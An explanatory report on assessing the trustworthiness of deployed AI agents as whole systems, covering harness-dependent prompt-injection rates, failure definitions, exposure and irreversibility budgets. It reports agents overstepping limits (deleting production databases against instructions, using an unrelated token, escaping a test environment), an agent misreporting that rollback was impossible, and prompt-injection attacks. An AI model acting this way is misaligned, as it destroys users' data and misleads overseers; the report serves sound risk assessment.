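# How to assess the trustworthiness of autonomous AI agents as deployed systems

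## What trust in a deployed agent means, and why testing the model does not settle it

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the result, and starts again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into real actions, such as a database query or a bank transfer, and passes the results back as new input.

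Companies already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. A chatbot's mistake is only text until a person acts on it, but an agent can take the wrong action itself. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) recounts several reported cases. In one, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, which affected records for more than 1,200 executives and companies. In another, an agent deleted the production database of the firm PocketOS, along with the backups. A small early error can also lead to a large action later in a long task, because each plan, tool call and stored memory feeds the next step (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*).

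The problem is worse in an open environment, where the agent meets documents, people and other agents that its operator does not know or control. Some of those people and agents have reasons to mislead it. Language models do not reliably separate the data they read from the instructions they follow, so a stranger can hide a command in an email or an invoice and sometimes get an agent to carry it out, an attack known as prompt injection. The same survey cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that meant a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

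An assessment therefore has to cover the whole deployed system, which consists of the model and its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and human supervisors, as actually run. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe how such a system can fail with no obviously broken part. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

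### Trust and trustworthiness

Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, define trust as a user's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as whether the system behaves safely, fairly and predictably enough to deserve that reliance. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats trust as a judgement about a particular context, which seems right because it makes little sense to call an agent trustworthy without naming the job.

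Suppose a company has an agent that pays its 2,000 supplier invoices a month, which average $1,500 each. The finance director watches it handle the first 500 without a mistake and stops checking. But an agent that mishandles one invoice in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of handling the first 500 correctly, if its mistakes are independent. The director therefore trusts the agent much more than the evidence justifies. It is just as easy to trust an agent too little, for instance by refusing to delegate to one that makes fewer mistakes than the clerk it would replace.

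*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), on students' use of a general-purpose agent, observes that the user must ask whether the agent acted correctly and also whether it should have acted at all, a judgement that advice does not require. The invoice agent, for example, might pay the right supplier the right amount but do so while the company is disputing the bill.

### What tests of the model measure

Most research on trustworthy AI has dealt with model-internal properties, which researchers can test on the model itself. Bias tests look for stereotypes or unequal treatment in a model's answers, often by comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Robustness tests measure how far performance drops on unfamiliar data or under deliberate attack. Interpretability research looks inside the model for the mechanisms that produce its outputs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a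 survey of agent security, describes the classical approach as measuring a static statistical property on fixed datasets.

These results help with decisions about the model, such as which of two candidates to buy, whether a new version has got worse, and whether a defect calls for retraining. A bank choosing a model to help screen loan applications should want the bias results early. But neither a bias score nor a robustness score from text-only tests helps decide how large a payment an agent should be allowed to make without a second signature. Bisconti and colleagues note that the environment in such tests is inert. The model cannot change a file or a permission, so the tester sees only its answer. In a live system, a model might weaken an approval rule while producing a safe-sounding message.

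The same model can be much more vulnerable to attack in one harness than in another. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested models in different harnesses on 128 cases, each pairing an ordinary task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads along the way, such as a configuration guide or a web page. They ran each case three times in a sandbox with simulated services. With the model GLM-5.2, the attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs in a harness called OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. Task completion rates were similar, at 95.3%, 96.8% and 92.9% respectively, so a buyer who compared only those rates would have missed the difference in security.

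The ranking of models also changed with the harness. MiniMax M3 failed less often under attack than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw (31.2% against 54.7%) but more often in Nanobot (26.8% against 12.6%), so which of the two is safer depends on the harness. *HarnessSafe* (2026) also found that safety scores varied by harness, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scoring 39.4 in one and 62.3 in another, though it made this comparison for only one model. Every case in HarnessRisk contains an attack, so its percentages do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. They do show that a model's result in one harness is weak evidence about the same model in another.

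### Outcomes, interactions and exposures

Assessment at system level measures what the model tests leave out. It covers outcomes, interactions and exposures.

An outcome is the state of the world after the agent finishes a task. For the invoice agent, the outcome is good if the right supplier received the right amount exactly once and nothing else changed that should not have. The agent's final message reporting success is at best weak evidence of a good outcome.

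Interactions are the system's dealings with users, suppliers and other agents. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied how much agents check one another's work and how long they stay suspicious after a partner fails. It concludes that single-agent benchmarks do not show these habits and that capability scores do not predict them. The tasks were arithmetic puzzles with one- and two-digit numbers, so the results are not good evidence of how agents would behave in procurement. The case for measuring interactions directly depends much less on the puzzles.

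Exposure is what could be lost through the agent, given what it can reach. It differs from outcomes because it exists before anything has gone wrong. An agent with a spotless record and unlimited access to the company's bank account has good outcomes but enormous exposure. Exposure depends largely on permissions, since a model without write access to files cannot corrupt them, and it also depends on the volume of use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI, contrasts a firm that occasionally runs an internal summarising bot with one that runs fleets of customer-service agents across all its products.

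The invented company can now put one model to two uses. In the first, the agent reads the month's invoices and writes an analysis of spending for the finance manager, and it can change nothing. In the second, it pays them. Every bias, robustness and interpretability result is the same in both cases, because the model is the same. To compare the losses it helps to split them up as Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, does:

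expected loss per invoice = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average cost of the harm

The middle term matters because a failure and a harm are different events. A wrong payment that a reviewer catches before it is sent is a near miss, while a failure that causes a loss is an incident. All the figures below are invented.

| | Analysing invoices, read-only | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misreading an invoice | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
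| Share of misreadings that cause a loss | all | half |
| Average cost of each loss | $40 of staff time | $1,500 |
| Expected loss per invoice | $0.04 | $0.75 |
| Expected loss per month | $80 | $1,500 |
| Loss if a whole day's 100 invoices go wrong | $4,000 | $150,000 |

The monthly averages differ by a factor of about 19. The outcome in the last row is more worrying, because one fraudster with a convincing notice of changed bank details might be enough to cause it. Two simplifications make the comparison look cleaner than it is. Read-only access is not harmless if the agent has any channel for sending text out, as the Copilot flaw showed. The example also holds the first row equal to isolate the effect of exposure, but a different harness would probably change the failure rate too. Srivastava's formula allows for this by making all three terms depend on the configured system.

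### The case for judging the whole system

Hua, Peng and colleagues make the most direct argument that the meaning of trust has to change in *Quantifying Trust* (April 2026). They argue that trust in an agent connected to payments or other assets depends on end-to-end outcomes: whether the agent completes the task, follows the user's intent, and avoids failures that cause material or psychological harm.

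The paper argues that people must hand over money, credentials or a codebase to get any use from such an agent, before they can check the result. Someone who orders a slide deck risks the fee, while asking an agent to exchange currency puts the currency itself at risk, and the possible loss may be far larger than either the fee or the benefit. Better training and safeguards make failure less likely but do not rule it out, so users who cannot limit their losses will keep agents to low-stakes work. In the paper's view, these users lack an enforceable promise about what happens after a failure. Its Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding payments and compensating users, tries to provide one.

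Hua and colleagues' conclusion that failure is unavoidable holds because an open environment keeps producing situations that nobody tested. This is a stronger reason than the one they give, which is that language models are inherently random. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (March 2026), Qi, Li and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, a setting that removes the random choice of words, and it still broke the rules in 4 of 24 test scenarios.

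The same paper offers something that Hua and colleagues do not, a definition of trustworthiness that an assessor could measure. It has five properties:

- Reliability: given a legitimate goal, the agent produces a correct and complete result. Refusing a harmless request counts as a failure.
- Robustness: the agent keeps to its intended behaviour when inputs are hostile, noisy or malformed.
- Safety: the agent stays within its permissions, and risky actions such as payments wait for confirmation.
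- Social-ethical alignment: the agent behaves fairly, does not manipulate, and protects other people's sensitive information, even under pressure.
- Operational integrity: the agent copes with tool failures and tight budgets, and leaves a record that an auditor can follow.

Qi and colleagues treat these as properties of the full deployed system, "weights + prompts + tools + guardrails". They also resist adding them into one score, since two systems with equal totals may have quite different faults. Formally, the trustworthiness of an agent *a* is a set of five averages,

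T(a) = E[m(a, s)], with each situation s drawn from P_deploy,

where *m* is the list of five measurements in situation *s*, and P_deploy is the mix of situations that the agent will meet in use. A benchmark draws its situations from some other mix, usually a cleaner and narrower one, and its averages can mislead for that reason alone.

This definition is good, but it depends on P_deploy, which nobody knows in advance for an open environment. A plain average also gives little weight to rare disasters, so the paper lets assessors weight severe scenarios more heavily, on a scale from 1 to 5. These weights are not estimates of financial loss. The five-property profile describes how a system tends to fail, but it provides little information about how much the company could lose.

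The paper's experiment is good evidence that the parts around the model matter. Qi and colleagues gave 13 models the same 100 scenarios and computed a risk-weighted failure score for each, which was the severity of the scenarios it failed as a share of the total severity. They then added two safeguards, a wrapper that marked everything the tools returned as untrusted data and a gate that blocked high-risk actions until they were confirmed. The score for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.481 to zero without any change to its weights. All 13 models improved, but Qwen3-32B's score fell only from 0.462 to 0.443.

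### What the model still decides

Qwen3-32B's failures support the case for testing models. Most came from users who asked outright for confidential disclosures or discriminatory treatment, which a wrapper that guards against planted text does not prevent. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model itself needs to change, for example through further training. However, in the 24-scenario pilot they counted an attempted forbidden action as a violation even if the gate stopped it. If they scored the larger suite the same way, part of that 0.443 consists of actions that never took effect. The figure would then measure what the model attempts more than what the system does, which is odd for a definition centred on deployed systems, but useful to anyone who doubts that the gate will always work.

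The results in HarnessRisk also indicate that some of the causes of a successful attack are in the model's weights. Although attack success varied greatly with the harness, Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate of any model in all three: 80.9% in OpenClaw, 55.2% in Nanobot and 65.6% in Hermes, where the margin was only 0.2 points.

Those causes are also common to every deployment of the model. Reid and colleagues observe that when many agents run from one specification, a single flaw repeats across all of them, which doesn't happen in a workforce of people who think independently. An operator studying its own payment log sees only a small fraction of these agents, while a laboratory that finds the flaw in the model has identified a problem that affects every deployment.

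Some failures are so rare that the logs are unlikely to contain them. Suppose that one invoice in 100,000 has a layout that makes the invented agent read the total in the wrong currency. At 2,000 invoices a month, the company would receive one about every four years. A robustness tester who varies layouts might find the fault in an afternoon. Interpretability could in principle reveal the mechanism behind a failure even earlier, before anyone has found an input that triggers it. This potential is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't yet justify raising the agent's payment limit.

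Some harms never become incidents. Suppose the agent pays every supplier correctly and within the contract's terms, but pays those with foreign-sounding names three days later than the rest. No supplier loses enough to complain, so the incident log stays empty while thousands of people get slightly worse treatment. Srivastava treats fairness as a separate dimension, covering how errors, benefits and harms are distributed across groups, and stresses that a system working as intended can still cause harm. A bias test on the model might reveal the tendency, and so might the payment records if somebody compared groups of suppliers. The objection therefore applies to assessments that only count incidents, not to system-level assessment in general.

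Hua and colleagues do not dispute this. They describe their framework as complementary to model-level safeguards. The safeguards reduce the probability of failure, they say, and the framework governs payment and compensation after a failure. The invoice table has a similar split, since work on the model mostly lowers the value in the first row. The rows for harm and cost depend on permissions, review and the sums involved, so benchmark data cannot fill them in.

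### The vocabulary of operational risk

Banks have dealt for decades with operational risk, which covers losses from failures in running the business rather than from bad loans or falling markets. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* (2023), part of the international rules for banks, defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This covers legal risk, including fines and private settlements, but not strategic or reputational risk. An agent that pays the wrong supplier clearly fits the definition, but one that embarrasses the company in public may cause damage that falls outside it. Anyone who applies the term to agents should therefore decide whether to include reputational risk.

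Operational risk depends on how often incidents happen (frequency) and how much each one costs (severity). A restaurant example shows why both are necessary (the numbers are again invented). The restaurant breaks ten glasses a week at $2 each, or $1,040 a year. It also has a one-in-100 chance each year of a kitchen fire costing $200,000, which averages $2,000 a year. Its expected loss, the long-run average, is $3,040 a year.

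Yet the restaurant will almost never have a year that costs the average of $3,040. In 99 years out of 100 it pays only for glasses, and in the remaining year, when the kitchen catches fire, it needs about $201,000. The part of a loss above the average is called the unexpected loss, a slightly misleading term because the owner knows that kitchens catch fire. The owner can budget for the glasses but needs insurance, savings or a sprinkler to deal with a fire.

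The two situations can have the same average outcome. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two coin flips. One pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails. The other pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. Bank regulation makes the same distinction. Under the BIS rules for credit risk, capital requirements are based on risk-weighted assets, which address unexpected losses, and banks calculate expected losses separately.

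For the invoice agent, a $150,000 loss in one day should weigh more heavily than losses of $1,500 a month in any decision about what the agent may do unsupervised. Measures such as value at risk and expected shortfall put figures on such large losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that operational-risk methods, which combine a distribution of frequency with a distribution of severity, suit agents better than the methods banks use for loans, because harmful agent events are rare, severe and poorly described by a fixed base rate. That is a fair reason to adopt the vocabulary of operational risk, but the calculations are harder to rely on because rare events with no stable rate are hard to estimate. Bank regulators have had difficulties with this too, and the operational-risk rules in force since 2023 no longer let banks set their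 capital requirements with internal models.

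## Defining the system, its failures and what it can damage

Counting an agent's failures, or estimating the damage they do, requires first deciding what belongs to the system, what it is for and what would count as failing. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs to state together a failure definition, an operating envelope (the tasks, users, tools and conditions the claim covers) and evidence. "Our agent is 99.9% reliable" means little without all three, since a vendor could honestly reach that figure by counting only crashes or by testing the agent only on tidy invoices.

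From here on, the example is a larger version of the invented company with the invoice agent. Its agent handles 120,000 invoices a year, still averaging $1,500 each, so it pays out $180 million a year, or about $720,000 each working day. Each invoice takes about 20 consequential tool calls, meaning calls where a mistake could do harm. The agent can release payments and edit suppliers' bank details.

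### The boundary and the operating envelope

The boundary separates the deployed system from its surroundings. For the invoice agent, the inside includes the model and its instructions, the harness, the invoice inbox, the links to the accounting software and the bank, and the clerk who reviews exceptions. The bank's fraud screening is harder to place. If the company counts it as inside, its loss estimates will depend on a safeguard that the bank can change without notice. The more cautious choice is to leave the screening outside and assume that a payment cannot be recovered once the agent sends it.

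The boundary also has to include every credential the agent could find, whether or not anyone meant to provide it. One of the deletions described below began when the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task.

Pan and colleagues ask that the envelope specify the intended users, the kinds of input, the assumptions about tools, the expected changes over time and the hostile conditions. The invented company writes that its agent handles PDF invoices in English or Spanish, in US dollars, for up to $90,000, from 3,000 approved suppliers. A clerk is on duty from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Anyone, including fraudsters, may email the inbox. Assuming honest senders would make the claim much easier to support, but it would leave out the conditions in which the company could lose the most.

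The company requires the agent to pass anything outside the envelope to the clerk. An invoice in euros, which is outside the envelope, will eventually arrive. If the agent pays it, the company counts this as a failure, because recognising the limits of the envelope is part of the agent's job.

### What counts as a failure

Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover wrong outcomes and also unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. Suppose the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details because an email asked it to, and the email is genuine. The right supplier gets the money, but the company still records the agent's failure as a near miss, because the agent would have made the same change for a fraudster.

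They also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. This is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model can write a fluent explanation afterward that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. The invented company defines process failures by what it can check in the log, such as whether the agent opened the purchase order before it paid.

The company needs a separate rule for escalating cases to a person. Pan and colleagues count escalation as a success when the agent lacks the information to act safely, while Qi and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Both are reasonable, but under the first rule an agent could escalate all 120,000 invoices and have a perfect record without processing any of them. So the company lists the conditions that justify escalation, such as a missing purchase order, and counts any other escalation as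 a minor failure.

The company then sorts failures into severity classes:

- Class 1: the failure costs staff time but no money leaves the company.
- Class 2: the company loses up to $10,000.
- Class 3: the company loses between $10,000 and $100,000.
- Class 4: the company loses more than $100,000, or an outsider obtains suppliers' bank details, whatever the cost.

A near miss goes into the class of the loss it could have caused. Otherwise, a $90,000 payment to a fraudster would be in Class 1 with the unnecessary escalations if the clerk stopped it at the last moment.

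Severity describes the damage, so the cause needs a separate classification. Pan and colleagues distinguish four levels at which failures arise. The invoice examples are invented.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model, the data it retrieves or the software gives a wrong result | The agent reads €1,500 as $1,500 |
| Operational loop | The agent skips a check, retries without limit or stops too late | A payment request times out and the agent sends it again without checking whether the first one went through |
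| Agentic conduct | The agent's actions go beyond what it is authorised to do | The agent edits bank details without the required phone confirmation |
| Network and governance | The arrangement of agents and supervisors lets errors through | A second agent approves payments from the first agent's summary and never sees the invoice |

Failures at different levels need different repairs. A better model may fix the misread currency, but the duplicate payment needs a software rule against paying the same invoice twice. One incident can also involve several levels. Pan and colleagues describe security tests in which an agent found a network path out of its test environment, carried on past the intended limits, affected real systems and revealed that nobody was supervising the environment properly. They assign one part of the incident to each level. An incident log should therefore have room for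 several causes, because investigators who can enter only one will tend to record whichever they noticed first.

For failures of conduct, they advise specifying the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. Permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive have to enforce these restrictions, because a sentence in the prompt does not.

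### The episode as the unit of counting

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) defines an episode as one bounded interaction of the agent with its environment. For the invoice agent, an episode runs from the arrival of an invoice until the agent pays it, rejects it or hands it over.

The choice of unit matters because a count of failures becomes a rate only when it is divided by the amount of work done. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode during road tests. Ranking the companies by the number of events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. For the invoice agent, invoices are a better unit than the roughly 2.4 million consequential calls it makes a year, because an invoice has an outcome that people can judge and a single call rarely does.

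Nagaraj and Lee connect the two units with a formula. If each call has a small chance *h* of being harmful, and an episode has *T* calls, then

P(at least one harmful action) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

With *h* at one in 20,000 and *T* at 20, about one invoice in 1,000 fails, which is the failure rate from the previous section and now means 120 failed invoices a year. Under the paper's formula, risk grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of steps, although the paper describes the growth as more than proportional. An agent that makes 40 calls therefore fails a little less than twice as often. The formula also treats calls as independent, which is doubtful under attack because a malicious instruction that the agent reads in the third of 20 calls can affect the remaining 17.

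Some damage continues after the episode that caused it. If the agent enters a fraudster's account number in a supplier's record while handling one invoice, it may process the supplier's next ten invoices correctly and still send all the money to the fraudster. The company should record one incident, in the episode where the agent made the edit, and add the later payments to its severity. Recording the edit and the ten payments separately, as eleven incidents, would make the agent look much less reliable than it is and hide how much a single edit can cost.

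### Why the role has to be defined

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as an insurance problem. Its unit of analysis combines a customer, a task and a trace (the log of the agent's tool calls and messages).

The customer belongs in the unit because the same action can cost one customer far more than another. In the profiles that Xu and colleagues constructed, the average value of exposed assets is $2,000 for a customer who uses the agent only for reading, $35,000 for a software company, and $250,000 for a financial operations team. The trace belongs there because two successful runs of the same task can differ in risk. In their worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live database. Of its ten actions, the eight reads and checks score zero for risk, the edit to the program scores 0.081, and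 the conversion scores 0.621. The conversion scores highest because the agent overwrote production records without a trial run, which a report that the task was complete would not have shown.

Xu and colleagues also require a defined role, which fixes the category of task, limits the permissions and produces traces that an insurer can compare. They hold that nobody can properly price an unrestricted general-purpose agent, and their theorem gives a statistical reason. It concerns how much better an insurer can predict losses from traces than from the name of the product alone:

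gain ≥ Δ − C·B²·R²·√((d·log n + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here Δ is the improvement that traces would bring with unlimited data, *n* is the number of past episodes and *d* is the number of features in the description of a trace. *B* is the largest possible loss, *R* limits the size of the features, *C* is a constant, and the inequality holds with probability 1 − δ. The subtracted term bounds how much of the improvement may be lost because data is limited. It shrinks as episodes accumulate and grows with *d*. A role limits *d* to the number of features per action times the largest number of actions. Xu and colleagues score five features per action, so if the invented company stops its agent after 30 calls, *d* is at most 150. An unrestricted agent has no agreed limit on *d*, so no number of past episodes is sure to be enough.

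Xu and colleagues conclude more than the theorem proves. It shows that enough comparable history allows useful prediction, but not that prediction fails without a role. It also assumes that episodes are independent, which would be false if many of them shared a flaw. Xu and colleagues accept that prediction is possible in principle, because an analyst could reduce any trace to a fixed number of features.

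Their practical argument for giving an agent a defined role is more convincing. Without one, a claims adjuster cannot verify why a trace was assigned to one risk class instead of another, and customers cannot tell which activities the insurance covers. Someone assessing an agent for internal use has much the same difficulty. A record of 5,000 successful travel bookings is little evidence of whether the same agent should be paying suppliers. A company that wants one agent for many jobs can still assess it, but only job by job, with separate permissions and a separate record for each.

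### Recording the configuration

Evidence about a deployed system applies to the version that produced it. Pan and colleagues ask for results from the exact configuration in use. They want the operator to document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects. Nagaraj and Lee also treat a vendor's update to the underlying model as a reason to validate the agent again. They propose a register of agents, based on the model inventories that banks keep. It records how long each agent works between human checks, how far people can reverse its actions and how much it can reach.

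The invoice agent's entry needs to include the model version, the full text of the prompt, the harness, the tool definitions, the permissions, the settings of each safeguard, the clerk's instructions and the agent's memory, if it has one. An agent that saves notes about suppliers changes its own configuration every day, and a false note can mislead it for months. Pan and colleagues would treat every lasting change an agent makes to itself as a new version that needs checking.

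A rule that evidence expires with every change is workable if the company retests only the parts that the change affects. Otherwise, a company that changes its system often would have no valid evidence. Someone still has to judge what each change affects. A new sentence in the agent's emails to suppliers probably affects very little, but a new model affects nearly everything. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the company will see only about 30,000 invoices under each version.

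### Permissions, including the unused ones

The company can map its exposure before the agent handles any invoices, starting from everything the agent's credentials allow, which is often more than the agent ever does. Nagaraj and Lee compare unused permissions to an undrawn credit line. Banks count part of such a line as exposure because borrowers tend to draw on it when they are in trouble. Similarly, a permission that goes unused in normal work may be used when an attacker takes control or the agent makes a mistake.

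The blast radius of an action is the set of accounts, records, systems or money that it can affect, so it should reflect what the agent's credentials permit under bad conditions. Nagaraj and Lee propose a conversion factor for the share of dormant capability that becomes active, but give no measured values for it. Until someone measures it, counting dormant permissions in full is safer.

Several accidents with coding agents, including the Replit and PocketOS deletions from the previous section, show how strongly permissions and backups affect the size of a loss. The Replit database belonged to Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders. He was building an application with the agent in July 2025 and, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, had repeatedly told it not to make changes. But the agent could still write to the production database during development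 work, so only its compliance with his instructions protected the data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive confirming that the company had backups and a one-click restore. Replit also began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. The model was at fault for ignoring the freeze and for giving advice that might have led a user to give up on recoverable data. SaaStr traces the bad advice partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's own documentation on backups, which is a fault in the system around the model.

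According to Fortune (2026), Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update another website when a small setup mistake on a new laptop kept the automation from correctly distinguishing real infrastructure from what was safe to delete. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) that the agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and wiped the platform.

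Grigorev had decided to run the new site on the same infrastructure as the course platform. Claude had advised him against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. The advice was good, but it did not limit what the command could destroy. The command deleted two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots he had relied on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day, according to a news report quoted on the forum Lemmy. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev discusses why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

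The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, has the clearest record of the permissions involved. In April 2026, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch in the company's test environment. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it allowed any operation. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands without the user's approval. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the newest copy that PocketOS could recover on its own was three months old.

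Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) notes that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Abdelwahab, on Railway's blog, writes that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. How easily a user could reverse a deletion therefore depended on how it was made. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the programming interface.

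A better model might have prevented some of these accidents, but they indicate that once an agent had sent the command, the loss depended on what the credentials could reach and whether a copy existed somewhere else. A case from July 2026 fits this pattern. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS, mistook a production environment for a test one. This time the backups saved only part of the data. An assessor cannot determine from these reports how often such deletions happen, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble.

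### Irreversible actions

Xu and colleagues offer a starting scale for how hard an action is to undo. It runs from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion:

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0.00 |
| Edit a file with version history | 0.10 |
| Add a database record, with rollback | 0.20 |
| Delete, with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an external message | 0.80 |
| Complete a financial transaction | 0.90 |
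| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

They multiply the rest of an action's risk score by this number, so an action that scores zero contributes no risk. They chose the default values themselves, and they advise users to replace any that backups or approval steps make inaccurate.

Reading scores zero on this scale, yet an agent that opens a confidential file without permission may already have breached a contract or a privacy law. Scoring each action separately can also miss later consequences. Changing a supplier's bank details counts as mild because the company can change them back in a minute, but it cannot reverse a payment run that has used the new details. The invented company therefore marks the edit as irreversible from the time of the next payment run.

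Nagaraj and Lee prove in their model that if human review cannot intercept an irreversible action, and the potential loss exceeds what the company will accept, no amount of detection or recovery makes the risk acceptable. The only remedy is to remove the agent's ability to take that action. They point out that the conclusion weakens if review can block the action. A required second signature before money leaves is such a review, so the result applies to the invoice agent only where it can pay without one.

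Hua and colleagues turn their contrast between the slide deck and the currency exchange into two classes of task, "fee-only" and "fund-involving". The distinction is useful, but it can understate risk. They class tax filing as fee-only, although the same paper lists penalties, audits and legal disputes among the consequences of a bad filing. The taxpayer hands over no money beforehand but can still lose many times the fee. A better test is how much the user could lose before somebody competent checks the result. Under that test, assigning an invoice to a cost category is low-stakes because the accountants review the categories each month. Changing bank details is high-stakes, even though no money moves at the time.

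### A budget for the whole fleet

A group of agents can exceed the total exposure its operator tolerates even when every action is within its individual limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) illustrates this with fifty purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. When a supplier's price alert gives every agent good reason to buy at once, each order is within its limit, but together the orders commit the company to a seven-figure position that nobody approved.

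The proposed remedy is an irreversibility budget, a running account of the losses that would remain after every refund, cancellation and recovery. Software outside the agents' control maintains it:

1. An agent proposes an action, and the software identifies its type from the tool and the request. The agent cannot choose the label.
2. The software charges the action a cautious estimate of the unrecoverable loss. In the simulation, a company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the charge is 52% of the value, because the loss stays below that level in 95% of cases.
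3. It checks the charge against the remaining budget of the agent, its workflow and the whole company.
4. If any of the three would go over, it refuses the action or refers it to a person. Otherwise it reserves the amount, and cancels the reservation if the action does not go ahead.

A $15,000 order thus uses up $7,800, and a budget of $250,000 has room for 32 of them.

Mohammadi simulated this fleet 300 times. With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in every run, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the budget, they never exceeded it. The factor reached 48 with a thousand agents, mostly because the simulation made the fleet twenty times larger without raising the tolerance. A more informative comparison is with an automatic stop that halted the fleet once observed losses reached the limit. When losses were observed with a delay, they still reached 2.2 times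 the limit, because the orders causing them had already gone out.

The budget also has drawbacks. It let through only 14% of the orders during the rush, and ordinary orders then had to wait until the next budget period. It depends heavily on correct charges. When colluding agents got final transfers labelled as refundable, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. When the event that triggered the rush also reduced recoveries from 75% to 25%, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, while the account still showed no problem.

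The charging rule would need to change for the invoice agent. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, the 95th-percentile loss on a payment is zero, so charging that amount would mean the budget never stopped anything. Charging every payment at full value would use up the budget on legitimate payments, which total $720,000 a day. The company could apply the budget only to risky types of payment, such as those to accounts whose details changed in the past 30 days, and charge these at full value. A fraudster who redirected many suppliers' payments at once would then soon exhaust the budget, which would stop further payments of that type.

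### The invoice agent's exposure table

The invented company can now list what its agent could damage. Its largest supplier receives $300,000 a month. The agent inherited its bank access from a finance manager, which explains the high payment limit and the two permissions it never uses.

| Permission | Normal use | Reach of a single action | Can the company undo it? | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
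| Read invoices and contracts | Every invoice | Terms and bank details of 3,000 suppliers | Not once the data has left the company | Recorded separately |
| Post entries in the accounts | Every invoice | One entry | Yes, with a correcting entry | $40 of staff time |
| Release a payment | 120,000 a year, none above $90,000 | $2 million, the bank's daily limit | Only if the bank recalls the money in time | $2 million |
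| Edit a supplier's bank details | 300 a year | All later payments to that supplier | The edit, yes; the payments, rarely | $300,000 if unnoticed for a month |
| Import bank details in bulk | Never | All 3,000 suppliers | The import, yes; the payments, rarely | $720,000 for each working day unnoticed |
| Delete supplier records | Never | The whole supplier file | Yes, from a nightly copy under separate credentials | $5,000 to re-enter a day's changes |

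The possible losses are what the company could lose if things went badly, however likely that is. The data row has no dollar figure because, as Nagaraj and Lee argue, there is no defensible way to convert leaked records into dollars. The company might still estimate its legal costs, but it should report the number of exposed suppliers alongside them.

Two of the largest figures come from access that the job does not require. The bank's limit is 22 times the largest invoice in the operating envelope, and the agent has no use for bulk imports. The company could reduce both exposures without learning anything more about the model. The figure for deleting records is low because the nightly copy has separate credentials. If the agent could delete the copy as well, the company would be in the same position as PocketOS before Railway found its data.

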